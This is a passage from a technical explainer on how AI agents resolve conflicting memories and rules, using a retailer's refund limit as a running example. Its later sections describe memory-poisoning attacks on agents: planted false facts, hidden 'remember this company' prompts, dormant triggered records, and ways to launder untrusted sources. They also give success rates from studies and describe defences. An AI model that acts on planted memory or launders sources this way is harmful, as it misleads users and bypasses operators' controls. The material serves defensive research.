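Suppose a manager tells the retailer's agent in conversation that refunds above $100 now need approval. A customer then asks for $150 back, and the agent spends a long time checking orders and delivery records. Before it can pay, the software compacts the conversation into this summary:

```
Customer wants $150 back for a damaged lamp.
Order and delivery confirmed.
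Next step: issue the refund.
```

Every line of the summary is accurate, and it includes all the agent needs to make the payment, but it omits the instruction to ask first. If the software then reloads the project file, the agent receives the old $200 limit, which seems to allow the refund. Compaction has removed the current rule and left the superseded one. Pinning would restore the manager's words, but the agent would then have two limits and would need a date on each to choose correctly.

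The customer's email claiming a $500 limit could lead to the second kind of loss. After the conversation ends, the agent might consolidate it in any of three ways:

| Memory note | Outcome | Effect on a later refund of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| No note about the limit | Omission | None, because the customer had no power to set a limit |
| "A customer claimed that the approval limit is $500." | Source kept | The agent can mention the claim but should check the policy |
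| "The approval limit for refunds is $500." | False upgrade | The agent may pay without asking |

Under the definition, the agent may use the email only to cite the customer's claim or look into it. The last note also implies that the agent may pay up to $500 without approval, which is not a permitted use. A stored label of "unendorsed" would indicate that the agent should not rely on the note.

The same label would not help with the existing note, "refunds up to $200 are fine". The note came from a rule the company issued, so a program that traced it to the company could correctly report an authorised source. AuthMem-Bench tests whether a source had the authority for a particular use, not whether a later rule has replaced it. To let the agent check for a later rule, the note needs a date and a link to the policy as well as a label. It could read: "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval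 (finance office's refund policy, version 4, in force from 1 March)." If the agent later shortens this to "the limit is $100", the figure will still be right, but nothing in the note will lead the agent to the new version when the policy next changes.

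## How to choose between copies that disagree

An agent can compare a memory note with other copies if the note names its version, date and issuing office, but it still needs a rule for choosing between copies that disagree. It could follow the newest copy, the figure that most copies give, or the copy from the highest-ranking source, or it could ask someone. For the retailer's refund limit, these rules give different answers. The table assumes that the customer's $500 email arrived today and that the agent tidied its memory note this morning.

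| Rule | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newest text | $500 | The email is the latest item |
| Newest rule from the finance office | $100 | The change of limit is its latest decision |
| Most copies | $200 | The project file and the memory note agree |
| Highest source | $100 | The retailer ranks the finance office's policy first |
| Ask | None yet | The agent waits for a manager |

### Newest wins

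Following the newest instruction is a sensible default when one office issues a series of instructions and each replaces the last. The agent should compare the dates when the rules took effect, since neither the date of a file nor its place in the loading order shows which rule is newer. A recent file may contain a copy of an old rule. Textual critics, who compare manuscripts to reconstruct a lost original, have a similar maxim that later copies are not necessarily worse, because a scribe may have copied a late manuscript from a very early one.

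A later statement may also not be an update. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on long simulated conversations with 12 invented users. Some later statements were real changes, such as a move to another city. Others were false statements about facts that cannot change, such as a birthplace, and the system should have kept the earlier version. On average, the systems answered 36% of questions correctly after a real change and 29% after a false contradiction. LangMem scored highest on real changes (50%) but tied for lowest on false contradictions (19%). The customer's email is like a false contradiction because it is newer than the policy but does not change it.

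### The effect of a false date

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, measured how strongly dates influence the choices of four small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). In a typical prompt, a current calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B and an old note puts it in Room A. The calendar is always right. When the old note was plain, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the others almost never did.

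The researchers then varied four features of the note: whether it was labeled as a note, whether its date was older or newer than the calendar entry's, whether its source sounded official, and whether it came first or last. Each feature had two settings, and they ran every scenario in all 16 combinations. They measured each feature's effect as the average rate at which a model followed the old note in the eight combinations with the misleading setting, minus the average for the other eight. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

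| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| No label | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| First position | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The newer date had the largest effect on the two larger models. A difference of one day was enough, and a longer gap added little. In a separate check, the larger models read dates more accurately. Plausibly, they interpreted the dates correctly and favored the copy with the newest date even though that date was false, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed similar effects of 53 and 41 points. All these models are far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents, so the percentages may not apply to those agents.

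An agent can create the same conditions without any deception, because rewriting its old $200 note gives the note a new date.

Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings they followed the old note more often. Giving every item a source and timestamp helped more, raising accuracy from 41% to 95% for the largest model but only from 49% to 79% for the smallest. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the outdated item before the model read the prompt, all four models scored between 95% and 100%.

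### Noticing that something has changed

An agent has to notice that two statements conflict before it can apply any of these rules. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without mentioning it. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a harder kind of scenario, the later remark is about a different subject. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, which makes cycling impractical for a while.

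The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, for a total of 1,200. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, one took the old fact for granted, and one requested help that depended on the new situation. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Its results varied widely by question:

| Question | Same fact changes | Change affects another fact |
|---|---|---|
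| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A question that assumes it does | 30% | 14% |
| A task that depends on the change | 71% | 55% |

A refund agent could fail in the same way. It might correctly answer $100 if asked for the limit. But if an employee then wrote "since refunds up to $200 don't need approval, please send the $150", it might accept the premise and pay.

Systems often failed even after finding the new information. LightMem, a memory system in the same test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those wrongly. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that checks related memories when new information arrives and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as stale or unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the prototype scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. It was much better at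 rejecting false premises than at applying changes in later tasks, where it scored 32% and 43% on the two kinds of scenario.

### Finding the copies before applying the rule

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, studied what happens between retrieving evidence and answering. Their test used numbered facts, some contradicting earlier ones, with an explicit rule that the higher number is newer. GPT-4o-mini received the same ten retrieved passages under each method.

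| Method | Average accuracy | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the passages and answers | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then a program picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the 10.8-point gain came with the separate listing step. Using a program instead of the model for the final choice added only 2.0 points. The listing methods also used a different prompt, output format and temperature setting (which controls randomness), so the experiment does not isolate the reason for the gain. A program still has the advantage of always making the same choice from the same list, and staff can inspect the list afterwards.

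The refund agent could use this method by listing each limit with its version and issuer, and a program would then select the finance office's highest version. But that would be the wrong choice for an auditor checking a payment made before the limit changed. Reddy and Challaram met a similar problem on 45 questions about ordinary conversations. Their method got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the questions that only direct answering got right, one was about a previous value and another required combining information over a period.

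An obsolete copy does more harm than other unneeded text. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, including the newest version of the fact they needed. When the other three statements were unrelated, two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In every new error, the model gave the obsolete answer. Many of the obsolete answers were true in the real world, while the newer ones were invented, so the models' general knowledge may have contributed, which it would not do for a retailer's old refund limit.

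Identifying the current instruction is harder after a long series of changes. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, changed an object's location up to eight times and asked a 4-billion-parameter model where it was. The model was always right after one change. After eight, its accuracy was 25% when it read the retrieved updates and 64.3% when each update had a sequence number. Software that determined the current value as each update arrived stayed at 100%. It did less well on natural conversations, where it missed changes that people mentioned in passing. The retailer's formal policy changes are closer to the object-location updates than to those conversations.

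### Most copies win

A majority is good evidence only if the copies are independent. Suppose a scribe leaves out a line and forty monasteries copy that scribe's manuscript. Forty-one manuscripts now lack the line, and one manuscript from another branch may be the only one that has it. Nineteenth-century scholars, most famously Karl Lachmann, dealt with this by grouping manuscripts by their shared errors. Two scribes can agree on a correct reading because both copied accurately, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistake separately, so a shared mistake suggests a common ancestor.

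An editor can draw a family tree, called a stemma, from these groups. If a copy's only source survives, the copy adds no evidence and the editor can set it aside. If several copies descend from one lost manuscript, they count as one witness to that manuscript's text.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose an employee reporting independently is four times as likely to report a $200 limit when the limit is $200 as when it is $100. Three such reports multiply the odds in favour of $200 by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of the employees copied the first, they would have written $200 whatever the limit was, so their reports don't change the odds and the total multiplier stays at 4.

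Shared errors can also show how an agent's notes are related. If ten briefs to subagents repeat the memory note's mistaken wording that refunds up to $200 "are fine", they probably come from the note and not from the project file. This method is less reliable when a scribe has compared several manuscripts or an agent has merged several notes. Recording each note's source when the agent writes it is easier than working out the source later, and it also helps against an attacker who plants agreeing notes.

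Even independent copies cannot establish that a rule is current. If three employees each read the policy in January, their agreement is good evidence of the limit in January, but not of whether it changed in March. An agent needs to know which text applies now, while textual criticism is a method for recovering an earlier text.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner who wants to know whether a bank account is a business account. A branch employee and a telephone agent both say it is, but a printed summary lists it as personal. The researchers recommend asking the bank for formal written confirmation instead of counting the two spoken answers as a majority. A majority vote can also be too close to settle a conflict. In their 193 conflicts over context-dependent preferences, the vote tied in 28.0% of cases and had a margin of at most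 one in 71.5%.

### Highest source wins

The retailer can resolve its conflict by ranking the finance office's policy above other sources on refund limits. The ranking has to be specific to a subject, because customers know their own addresses better than the finance office does. Ranking sources also doesn't settle a conflict between two versions from the same office. Lawyers handle this by combining rank with date, so that a higher law prevails over a lower one, and a later law prevails over an earlier one of the same rank.

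A ranking works only if each document is what it appears to be. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a clinic has recorded that a child must not have ibuprofen. The mother says a paediatrician approved the drug, and she suspects the clinic has mixed in another patient's record. Always ranking formal records above family members would settle the matter too early, because the record may belong to a different child. The researchers recommend having the paediatrician reconcile the records before anyone issues a new instruction.

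Software should apply the ranking where possible. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiment, an official-sounding source raised the models' reliance on an outdated note by only 11 to 14 points, much less than a newer date did for the larger models. It is useful for a model to resist false claims of authority, but one that gives little weight to sources may also overlook genuine claims.

### Asking when the copies leave no answer

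Some conflicts cannot be resolved from the stored evidence. Yang and colleagues built 541 such conflicts, in which preferences depended on an unstated context, behaviour kept changing, or sources disagreed. They gave five models the full evidence and had two other models score how well each response noticed the conflict, explained it, matched its confidence to the evidence, asked for missing information and stayed faithful to the memories. The best model scored less than 15 out of 20. All five scored lowest on asking for missing information, and they were better at describing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it.

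Always asking the user is also a poor solution, because it delays people even when a conditional answer would be enough. The researchers had models choose among six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask the user, verify with a source, defer, or try something reversible. They told the models to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justified and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. When sources conflicted, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to verify in 74% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to an answer in 40%. The scoring rewarded caution and good questions, so it does not show which behaviour users would prefer.

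An agent can only ask about a conflict that its memory has preserved. If the memory system stores only the $200 limit, the agent can't tell that there was a conflict. Among the four memory systems in the study, Letta kept the full conflict in 91.7% of cases and MemOS in 46.2%.

The refund agent needs to ask only when the copies would lead to different actions. If one copy sets the approval limit at $100 and another at $200, an $80 refund needs no approval under either limit, and a $250 refund needs it under both. A $150 refund needs approval only under the $100 limit, so the agent has to check the policy or ask a manager. It should then store the answer so that it doesn't have to ask again. In Qin and Lu's tests, software that recorded a conflict as open and later marked it as settled gave the right answer 97.9% of the time after the settlement, compared with 57.1% for a model that had to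 reread the original reports.

### The Conflict Resolution Tracer

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, combine recency, source and abstention in a program called the Conflict Resolution Tracer. It sits between a group of agents and their shared memory, and no language model takes part in its decisions. When an agent tries to store a claim, the Tracer works through four stages:

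1. **Check the source.** The Tracer rejects a claim with unexpected fields, such as an authority score that the agent has given itself. It then adds its own record of the source and time, and calculates an evidence score.
2. **Check for loops and lock the entry.** If the stored value keeps switching back and forth, the Tracer freezes the entry, which stops agents from establishing a claim by repeating it. Otherwise it locks the entry so that no other agent can change it at the same moment.
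3. **Compare the claims.** If the new claim contradicts the stored one, the Tracer scores both.
4. **Save the result.** The winner becomes the active value and the loser goes into an archive. If the scores are too close, the existing value stays active and the Tracer saves the new claim as a pending alternative.

By default, the score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

*score = (R + C + T) / 3*

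*R* is recency. It starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours, so *R* = 2^(−age in hours / 24).

*C* is the strength of the evidence, which is a value for the type of source multiplied by the evidence's relevance. User input has a value of 1.00 if the system's gateway has attested it. A database record has a value of 0.90, tool output 0.85, a document 0.75, and an agent's unsupported claim 0.30. Unsigned or unattested evidence has a value of 0.10. The Tracer does not use the agent's stated confidence.

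*T* is the agent's record of being right in the same subject area. A new agent starts at 0.5, and an old record drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days.

If the two scores differ by at least 0.05, the higher one wins. Otherwise the Tracer abstains.

The Tracer does not determine whether two claims come from the same source. Some methods for combining databases correct for copying, but Jlassi and colleagues point out that these methods analyse a whole collection at once, while a live memory has to resolve each claim as it arrives.

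### Fewer wrong overwrites and fewer decisions

The researchers compared the Tracer with a system in which the last write always wins. They used rumours from Twitter, questions with conflicting web sources, and an artificial set of agent memories. They could not use the rumour data to measure wrong overwrites, in which the right value was available but the system chose another.

| Test | System | Cases decided | Correct when decided | Wrong overwrites |
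|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | Last write wins | 100% | 16.0% | Not measured |
| | Tracer | 73.7% | 17.7% | Not measured |
| Web questions | Last write wins | 89.5% | 38.4% | 54 |
| | Tracer | 20.6% | 42.2% | 4 |
| Artificial memories | Last write wins | 96.6% | 58.8% | 777 |
| | Tracer | 57.7% | 69.2% | 254 |

The Tracer was right more often when it made a decision. This gain was statistically significant for the artificial memories, but the differences for rumours and web questions could be chance. The fall in wrong overwrites was significant in both tests that measured it, even after allowing for the smaller number of decisions. As a share of decided cases, wrong overwrites fell from 12.2% to 3.9% for web questions and from 23.3% to 12.7% for artificial memories.

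If abstentions count as errors, last-write-wins was more accurate in all three tests. On the web questions, the Tracer abstained 341 more times and avoided 50 wrong overwrites, or about seven extra abstentions for each wrong overwrite avoided. For the artificial memories, the ratio was about 2.6 to 1. On these figures, the Tracer is worthwhile for web questions if a wrong overwrite does more than about seven times as much harm as an abstention. A payment limit may meet that condition, because a manager can check it quickly and a wrong limit could affect many refunds.

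The web test provides little evidence about the full formula because the researchers held recency and trust at the same neutral value for every claim, so only the evidence scores could separate the claims. In a test of repeatability, the Tracer always reached the same result when claims arrived one at a time. When agents wrote simultaneously, it lost no data, but the value it marked as active could vary from run to run. The retailer would want this fixed before using the Tracer for refund limits.

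### The refund rule in the Tracer

Suppose a manager tells the system that refunds above $100 need approval, and the gateway attests the message. Later, an agent claims without support that the limit is $200. Both claims have relevance 1 and neutral trust of 0.5. After 72 hours the manager's recency has halved three times, from 1 to 0.125, so the scores are:

*Manager's $100 rule: (0.125 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.542*

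*Agent's $200 claim: (1 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.600*

The gap is 0.058, so the agent's unsupported claim replaces the manager's rule. The result depends on when the agent makes its claim:

| Age of the $100 rule | Its score | Score of the fresh $200 claim | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.067 | $100 wins |
| 48 hours | 0.583 | 0.600 | 0.017 | The Tracer abstains |
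| 72 hours | 0.542 | 0.600 | 0.058 | $200 wins |

Under the formula, the manager's rule wins for about 28 hours. The Tracer then abstains until the rule is about 66 hours old, after which any fresh claim of this kind wins. Abstaining is safe here because the $100 rule stays active. Once the $200 claim wins, the refund agent would pay a $150 refund without asking.

The evidence score does not measure whether the source is allowed to set a refund limit. If the gateway attested customers' messages as user input, a customer's fresh claim that the limit is $500 would score 0.833. The finance office's policy would score 0.750 even on the day it was issued, because it is classed as a document, so the customer's claim would outrank the policy.

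### Why instructions should not fade with age

A falling recency score makes sense for observations because they become less likely to still be true as time passes. If an agent saw ten lamps in stock on Monday, customers may have bought some by Thursday without anyone telling the agent.

An instruction is different because it normally stays in force until someone with authority changes it or it reaches a stated end date. If the retailer's system records every change, three days without a new entry are evidence that the limit has not changed. Age matters only because the system might have missed a change. Suppose changes occur at a constant rate, with an even chance that the limit changes within a year, and the system misses one change in ten. The chance that the recorded limit is still in force would then take ten years to fall to half, compared with the Tracer's default of 24 hours for recency.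 Even then, an old date would be a reason to check the policy, but it would not make an unsupported claim of $200 more credible.

Jlassi and colleagues let operators change the half-life and the weights, and do not present equal weights as the best choice. Different settings would protect the manager's rule, but they would also affect genuine changes. If a manager sets one limit and later replaces it, both messages have the same evidence and trust scores, so only recency can separate them. The last column of the table shows how old the first message must be before the second can replace it.

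| Setting | $100 rule after 72 hours | Fresh $200 claim | Wait before a genuine change wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.542 | 0.600 | 5.6 hours |
| Half-life of 30 days | 0.811 | 0.600 | 7 days |
| Weights: recency 0.2, evidence 0.4, trust 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.520 | 10 hours |
| Weights: recency 0, evidence 0.5, trust 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.400 | It never wins |

With a 30-day half-life, if a manager corrected the limit after two days, the old limit would still be active and the correction would be pending. An unsupported claim would also override the manager's rule after about 82 days. With no weight on recency, such a claim could never override the manager's rule, but it could never override an obsolete rule from the same kind of source either.

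Explicit supersession avoids this trade-off. The finance office could issue the $100 limit as version 4 and state that it replaces version 3. The software would check that the office has authority over refund limits, then immediately stop considering version 3, whatever its age. An agent has no authority to issue a limit, so its claim of $200 could not replace version 4 and the software would not need to score it.

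Qin and Lu show why the software should also record which version replaced which. They stored a wrong update, retracted it without restating the earlier value, and checked whether the software could restore that value. It did in every case where it had kept the old value and linked it to its replacement, and in none where it had deleted the old value. Their software orders updates by arrival, and they leave delayed reports and conflicts of authority to future work. The retailer would therefore have to add its own check on who issued a change and when it takes effect. Otherwise, a late message repeating the $200 limit could supersede the current rule.

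## Poisoned memory and forged provenance

Version numbers and links between versions protect the refund rule against old copies, but they don't stop an outsider from getting a false rule into the agent's memory. Memory poisoning often starts with text that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The agent or its software turns the text into a note, and the note affects later sessions. An attacker has to get a poisoned note into the store only once, whereas the instructions in an ordinary prompt injection work only while they are in the context.

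### How an email becomes a rule

Even without an attacker, consolidation can turn the invented customer's email into a note that gives $500 as the limit and doesn't mention the customer. If someone else asks for a $150 refund weeks later, the memory software may retrieve that note because it closely matches a question about refund limits. The agent then treats the figure as something it learned from the company and follows the note instead of the finance office's policy. An attacker can make this more likely by wording the claim as a routine fact.

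Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks of this kind on agents that handle email and calendars. The attacker could send messages but had no access to the agent or its memory. In one example, the attacker emails the agent a false new address for a colleague. The agent stores it, and when the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the planted items reached memory, and the activation rate averaged about 60%.

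Companies have tried something similar to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button gives the visitor's AI assistant a prompt, and the hidden part asks it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many assistants stored the text. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* points out that a stored entry can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, including health and finance, without the user knowing.

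Attackers can also use poisoned memory as one step in a larger attack. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a chain of flaws, found by the security company Varonis, that could let an attacker combine poisoned memory with malicious links to extract sensitive data. Microsoft has since patched the flaws.

### How often planted memories take effect

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways in which text enters an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving useful information, save a summary during compaction, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

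They also list nine weaknesses that make these routes exploitable: two in models, two in prompts and five in system design. For example, a model can't reliably tell where a statement came from once several sources share its context. A prompt may tell the agent only to save "important" information, and most systems store whatever the agent chooses without checking it.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attacks of six kinds. In each test, the agent comes across the planted text during a normal task. The researchers then inspect its memory and ask it about a related subject in a new session. They tested OpenClaw and another agent, HERMES, both running on gpt-oss-120b. The "stored and used" columns show the share of attacks that reached memory multiplied by the share of those that later affected the agent.

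| Kind of planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Request that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
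| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

The customer's email is closest to a plausible false fact. Attacks of this kind succeeded from start to finish in about 1 in 200 attempts on OpenClaw, but in more than 1 in 4 on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. OpenClaw uses stored notes only when the agent searches for them, whereas HERMES saves information more freely and loads it into the system prompt at the start of each session. This also puts a customer's claim in the part of the context that normally holds the developer's instructions. Results with other models may differ, and many of the test cases supplied the planted text directly, already labelled as outside data.

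*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. Some plant one false record. Others plant several records that each look harmless but mislead the agent when it reads them together. The rest plant a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response.

| Attack | No defence | Ranking by source reliability | Consistency check before storage | Several defences combined |
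|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45.4% | 43.7% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several records that work together | 51.7% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| A record that waits for a situation | 76.7% | 71.8% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 52.4% | 20.1% | 10.7% |

Checks before storage work best when a record is visibly harmful. They are weaker against the other two kinds because the harm appears only later. A $500 note would also change nothing until somebody asked for a refund between $100 and $500. Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the retrieved memories and reran the tests to confirm that those records had caused the bad responses. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses returned to normal.

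Genuine notes on the same subject can crowd out planted ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make a health-records agent confuse two patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six ordinary entries, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to 7% and 0%, respectively. The tests covered only one pair of patients, and the software retrieved notes by counting differences in characters. An attacker who words a note to match the expected question may succeed more often.

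### Why screening misses a plausible lie

Many systems use detectors to screen incoming text for hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on their attacks. The best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of attacks that read like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the detectors to memory poisoning made little difference overall.

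In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested an even simpler attack on LongMemEval, a test in which an agent answers questions from long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi had a model write three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, then added them to the agent's memory. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of its memory and contained no instructions or tricks, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false memory was the top search result for every question.

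The memory system screened every entry before storing it, but it refused none of the 360 false memories. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83% of attacks that hid instructions in tool results. A better detector of suspicious wording would probably not help, because the only thing wrong with these memories was that they were untrue. "The limit is $500" looks no more suspicious than "the limit is $100". Software can tell which is right only by checking a source outside the text, such as the finance office's policy.

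### Three ways to launder a source

If the wording can't show which note to trust, software can go by where each note came from, but attackers can interfere with that too. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to hide that a note came from an untrusted source.

One is the agent's own summary, as with the $500 note. The rewording makes the claim look like the agent's work, and the summary may lose any recorded link to the email.

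Another attack uses a trusted tool that repeats untrusted content. The retailer's order system might have a field for customer comments. When the agent looks up an order, the $500 claim comes back as the output of a company system.

An attacker can also make a claim look corroborated by placing it in three emails and a product review. An agent that counts sources will find four that agree, although one person wrote them all.

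Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an item's authority without real consent. Let *D(x)* be the authority that a defence gives to item *x*, and let *τ* be one or more laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *τ*,

*D(τ(x)) > D(x)*

An attacker can manipulate a program that scores how trustworthy a note sounds, because a paraphrase can sound more trustworthy than the original. They can also manipulate one that traces notes to their sources but trusts a note when the trace is inconclusive.

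Louck's alternative is TMA-NM, short for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". A separate program, the monitor, labels each item when it enters memory, based on the channel it arrived through, and the agent cannot change the label. Anything made from untrusted material inherits the untrusted label, however the agent rewords it. The monitor trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed to the tool was trusted.

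The rule for tools leaves a gap in the order-system example. The agent passes in only an order number, which may be trustworthy, but the customer's comments are already stored in the system. If the retailer has approved the whole system as a trusted tool, the monitor will label those comments as trusted. To prevent this, the retailer would need to exclude the comments field from that approval.

### The authorisation check

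TMA-NM lets the agent read untrusted notes but limits what they can cause. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, the monitor works through these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the payee.
2. List the untrusted memories that support this value.
3. If there are none, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, count the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
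5. Otherwise, look for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, mark it as used and allow the action.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

Two sources are independent if they have different identities, belong to different administrative domains and don't draw on the same data. The authorisation in step 5 covers a particular tool, value and amount, and can be used only once. An attacker therefore can't get approval for one payee and then substitute another.

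The refund request contains a $150 amount and a payee, but not the poisoned $500 limit, which only explains why the agent didn't ask a manager. To apply this method, the retailer would have to make that reason part of the request, for instance by requiring the agent to tell the payment tool which approval limit it relied on. Step 2 would then find that the note was based on the email, step 4 would find no company source for the $500 limit, and step 5 would find no approval. The monitor would refuse the payment until a manager approved that refund.

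The check does not show whether a rule is in force. If the agent relies on the old $200 line in the project file, the monitor finds no untrusted memory in step 2 and allows the payment in step 3. The agent's own note, "refunds up to $200 are fine", is less clear. Under Louck's labels, an agent's note may inform an answer but not authorise an action. But the algorithm as written blocks only values that come from untrusted items. The retailer should follow the stricter rule and make the agent find the policy behind its note.

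### What the formal model proves

Louck wrote a simplified version of the system in TLA+, a language for describing how software can behave step by step. A program then checked every state that this model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. It counts an action as unauthorised if an untrusted item causes it without either two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation from the user. Louck proved three results about the model:

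- A defence that judges a memory by its content, or by a link to its source that depends on its content, can allow an unauthorised action. The checker found an example in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it.
- Without labels that the monitor fixes at the time of writing, an unauthorised action is possible.
- With those labels and the authorisation check, no unauthorised action occurs in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states.

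The checker also confirmed that no single step can lead from a state that meets the model's safety conditions to one that breaks them. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions, but has not yet checked that part by computer.

All three results assume that the monitor labels every channel correctly and that the attacker cannot forge labels or control the user's approvals. A working system must also identify which memory the agent used. It can read a payee from a payment request, but it may be unable to trace a value that the agent pieced together from several fragments.

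In experiments with eight models, Louck compared the check with other types of defence. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing notes to their sources | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each laundering route, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2%. These results follow largely from how the check works, so they are better evidence that Louck implemented it correctly than that it would stop attacks in a real company. TMA-NM also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources supported, but it required a user to confirm each legitimate action that only an outside source supported.

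### The least authoritative source

A single note may combine material from several sources. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, deal with this in their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. They assign authority to each claim in a note instead of to the whole note. For a claim *q* in a note *m*, the rule is:

*authority of q in m ≤ lowest authority of any source that supports q*

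From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The firewall compares a claim's level with the risk of the action. External support is enough to read data, but a payment needs at least user-confirmed support. The platform can raise a claim's authority by recording a confirmation for a specific user, target, type of risk and scope. Words in the note such as "the user confirmed this" have no effect.

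Suppose the refund agent reads the policy document and the customer's email in one session and writes: "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. For damaged goods, the limit is $500." The table also shows what happens if the agent combines the two sources into one sentence.

| Claim | Supporting source | Highest authority the claim can have |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval | Policy document | The policy's |
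| The limit for damaged goods is $500 | Customer's email | External |
| Company policy sets a $500 limit for damaged goods | Both | External |

The agent can discuss the $500 figure with the customer but cannot use it to justify a payment. The policy's claim keeps its authority even though it shares a note with the email's claim, which is an advantage over labelling whole notes. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) points out that when Zhan and colleagues gave each merged note the lowest label of any of its sources, task success fell to about 5%.

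Before using the rule, the retailer should have the platform record the finance office's confirmation of the policy and what it covers. Otherwise, if the agent opens the policy with a search tool, the policy counts only as trusted-tool material, a trust level too low for payments. The firewall would then stop even an $80 refund that needs no approval.

The rule can also weaken a true claim when sources agree. If the customer's email also mentioned the $100 limit, and the software listed both texts as support for it, the claim would have only as much authority as the email. An outsider could then undermine a company policy by repeating it. To prevent this, the software should keep a separate record for each source and have the agent cite the policy's record when it acts.

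In tests on notes written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 93% of the synthetic attacks succeeded without a defence. With the firewall, none succeeded, and every confirmed legitimate action went through. Writing the source into the note without enforcing it did not stop the attacks, as 97% and 100% still succeeded with such notes from two smaller models.

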